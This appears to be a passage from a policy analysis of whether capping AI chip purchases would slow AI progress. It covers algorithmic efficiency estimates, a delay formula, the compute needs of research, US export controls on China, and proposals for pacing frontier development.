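Efficiency starts at 1 on a chosen date. If better algorithms and training data later let developers reach the same performance with a third of the computation, efficiency has risen to 3. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then reaches the performance that required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

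The delay that a shortage of chips causes follows from this:

delay in years = log(compute shortfall) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

Suppose one developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a capped developer can use only a tenth as much, 10²⁶. If efficiency triples each year, the capped developer can match that model after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the delay is about 1.3 years. The capped developer will still be behind, because the first will have trained a better model by then. But if the original model was dangerous, the capped developer will be able to build one like it.

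### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical review revised in February 2026, cites two other estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, one a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

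Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a measure of capability that worked across many years, because models soon get nearly full marks on any single test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. They then described each model with a simple equation, using natural logarithms:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

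Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. This result is sensitive to k. One generation of Meta's models implies a fourfold gain, and another implies a twentyfold gain. The full range is 1 to 50.

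By the same figures, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If training compute had stopped growing but research had carried on as before, between a fifth and nine tenths of that progress would still have happened.

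MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that another developer has already reached. For each level on an index of ten tests, it tracks the least training compute that had been enough to reach it. That amount fell 16-fold per year for the median level and about 60-fold per year in a weighted average. Overall, MIRI expects a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

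Individual levels showed yearly gains ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic commenting on the full LessWrong post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median about the same, and the critic accepted that this suspicion was wrong. A remaining objection is that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, so part of the measured gain may not carry over to real work.

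Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate is the better guide to how long a cap on one country would keep it from reaching a known capability. The rate of progress at the frontier matters more for a worldwide cap.

The table applies the formula to the main estimates. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which a buyer under a constant cap has, after five years, about a thirteenth as many chips as a buyer growing at the industry's pace.

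| Basis of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Frontier models up to 2025 | 6× | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10× | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| MIRI's expectation for catching up | 20× | 9 months | 10 months |
| MIRI's weighted average for catching up | 60× | 7 months | 8 months |

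### Whether better methods need more chips

These delays hold only if efficiency would improve as fast under a cap as without one. It might not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for inference or the training runs themselves.

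Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this dependence to its limit. In their model, progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments and on how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

λ is the benefit of more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero as well. A cap that held the stock of chips constant would then eventually halt most progress, instead of removing a little under half of it.

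They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, and found that the slowdown would delay models that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Those dates extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but Ho and colleagues cite evidence that it has doubled about every four months since 2024. The dates may therefore be too late, though the link between compute growth and time horizon growth could still hold.

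Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two AI model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose steadily with training compute, at a similar rate in both families. This supports their account of what training compute does, but it does not test their assumption that new algorithms need growing amounts of experimental compute, which they call contestable.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation, and all the later refinements they tested together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's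 advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extrapolating to the typical large run of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

If most gains work this way, a developer with few chips gets less from a new method than one with many, and the delay formula understates the effect of a cap. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, Epoch AI notes that their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their largest figures are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found the same effect negligible in historical data. Capabilities also improved during a recent year in which training compute grew little, and Epoch AI thinks better data explain this more easily than gains of this kind do.

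*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that a cap would not slow research much. It lists 36 improvements in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

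Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing at large scale. He also found that the amount of hardware used roughly doubles each year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. A company allowed to buy 100,000 a year would still have enough for many such improvements. A cap of this size would therefore limit how many ideas the company could test at once, especially at full scale, but it would rule out few of them.

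#### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when this could speed up progress even if compute and human labour don't grow. That question would apply under a strict cap once the stock of chips stopped growing.

In their basic model, better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is and make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by more than 1% through these two effects combined, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the pace by less, progress slows unless developers add people or chips.

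Cunningham and colleagues estimate that freezing the number of chips would not be enough to stop AI progress from accelerating if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on the method of Ho and colleagues, raised research productivity by more than 15%. Their rough estimate since AI coding agents arrived is 9% per point, and it appears to be rising. But they warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken this feedback loop, and a cap would make that shortage worse.

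### Getting around a shortage of training compute

Developers can also change how they divide compute between training a model and running it. OpenAI did so with GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine a model.

Until recently, developers typically spent 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason at length before answering. Using these methods, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now take $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

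A ceiling on training runs would not have limited this gain, but a purchase cap would have limited some of it, because OpenAI also needed chips for the experiments that produced the new methods. Its projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total. The saving on training runs seems to have been temporary. Epoch AI predicted GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the second-hand figure of just under 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction.

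Longer reasoning also takes more computation per answer. If a company with a fixed number of chips lets its model compute ten times as long per question, it can answer only a tenth as many. A purchase cap would therefore restrict how widely the company could offer its best service, but it could still use that service on a few important problems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a limit on chip purchases does little to stop its use.

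A developer can also save chips by training a smaller model for longer. Halving the parameters and doubling the training text keeps training compute the same and halves the compute needed for each answer. Meta trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text. The smaller one took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs about a fiftieth as much compute to run. It is much less capable, but a company that uses such a model for routine questions frees chips for training.

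Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save the most compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which used 3% of the training compute of the language model BERT and kept 97% of its performance. But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with a model that already exists. If only one country had a cap, its developers could learn from stronger models abroad. Under a worldwide cap, they could learn only from models trained within the cap or before it.

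### What export controls on China show

The US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China is the closest thing to a test of a compute cap. It mainly limits which chips Chinese companies may buy rather than how many, but it also aims to keep computing power away from developers.

Chinese companies have nevertheless produced strong models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on DeepSeek's hardware, and argues that even the strictest controls would not stop progress in language models. Epoch AI says DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. More generally, Epoch expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in under a year through open models, which anyone can download.

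These gaps look short compared with the difference in hardware. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If that were the only difference, the delay formula would put Chinese developers about 1.8 years behind at a threefold efficiency gain, and ten months behind at a tenfold gain. A shorter lag could mean that efficiency improves faster than threefold, or that Chinese developers had more help than the controls were supposed to allow. Several kinds of help are likely:

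- Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced chips in 2024 alone.
- Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, which US rules did not clearly restrict until November 2026.
- Chips that companies bought before the controls tightened still work. Barnett thinks that China and other rivals probably already have enough hardware for the algorithmic research they do now.
- Chinese manufacturers make AI chips of their own.
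- Chinese developers can read published research and distil American models.

All of these would make the controls look weaker than a cap that everyone obeyed. But Chinese companies may trail for reasons unrelated to chips, such as money or experience, which would make the controls look stronger. Nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. The record is good evidence that a leaky restriction on one country does not keep its developers far from the frontier for long, but much weaker evidence about a worldwide cap, which would leave no unrestricted American models to copy.

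### The dispute over slowing AI by limiting compute

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out what the United States could do at home. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which has also proposed an international plan with permits for building compute. Their domestic proposal has four options:

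- **A pause:** companies would temporarily stop improving their models, for example by using all of their compute to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares:** companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results of that research.
- **A delay:** companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
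- **A limit on risk:** outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

None of these options limits how many chips a company may buy. The second leaves 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including making models more capable. For a company with 500,000 H100s, that is 25,000 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, over half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the company doubled its stock of chips, that compute would double too. Lifland and colleagues would measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly. A purchase cap could serve part of the same purpose by limiting the total compute to which the shares apply.

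Those who want to halt AI development think that limits on compute are not enough. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some research on algorithms to hold AI back for more than a few months. MIRI would allow medium-sized training runs to use only algorithms that existed before its proposed agreement. Inspectors would find such rules harder to check than a count of chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the frontier but would work far less well once AI systems could do the research.

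Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the American think tank Institute for Progress, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, August 2026). If slowing became necessary, they would first define when automated AI research poses severe risks. Past that threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

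Their criteria for good policy count against a purchase cap. They want measures that affect only dangerous activities and do not slow the spread of existing AI, but a cap would also take chips from hospitals and from companies serving ordinary users. However, the minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues propose would also redirect compute. The two groups differ mainly over whether, and how soon, the government should compel companies to redirect it.

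Fist and colleagues also warn against rules that concentrate power in a few companies or put cautious countries at a disadvantage. Allowances based on past purchases would preserve the largest companies' lead, while equal allowances would let it shrink as their old chips wore out. Based on the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, companies with the most compute would also gain the most from new algorithms, which would increase the risk of concentration.

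Countries outside the scheme would benefit more directly. If the United States froze its stock of AI chips, a rival with a seventh as many that increased its stock 2.5-fold a year would catch up in a little over two years. It would first have to obtain the chips, which US export controls are designed to prevent. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That effect would last only as long as Chinese developers relied on American work. A company with its own chips and researchers could carry on, so Barnett expects almost any lasting restraint to require countries to verify one another's compliance.
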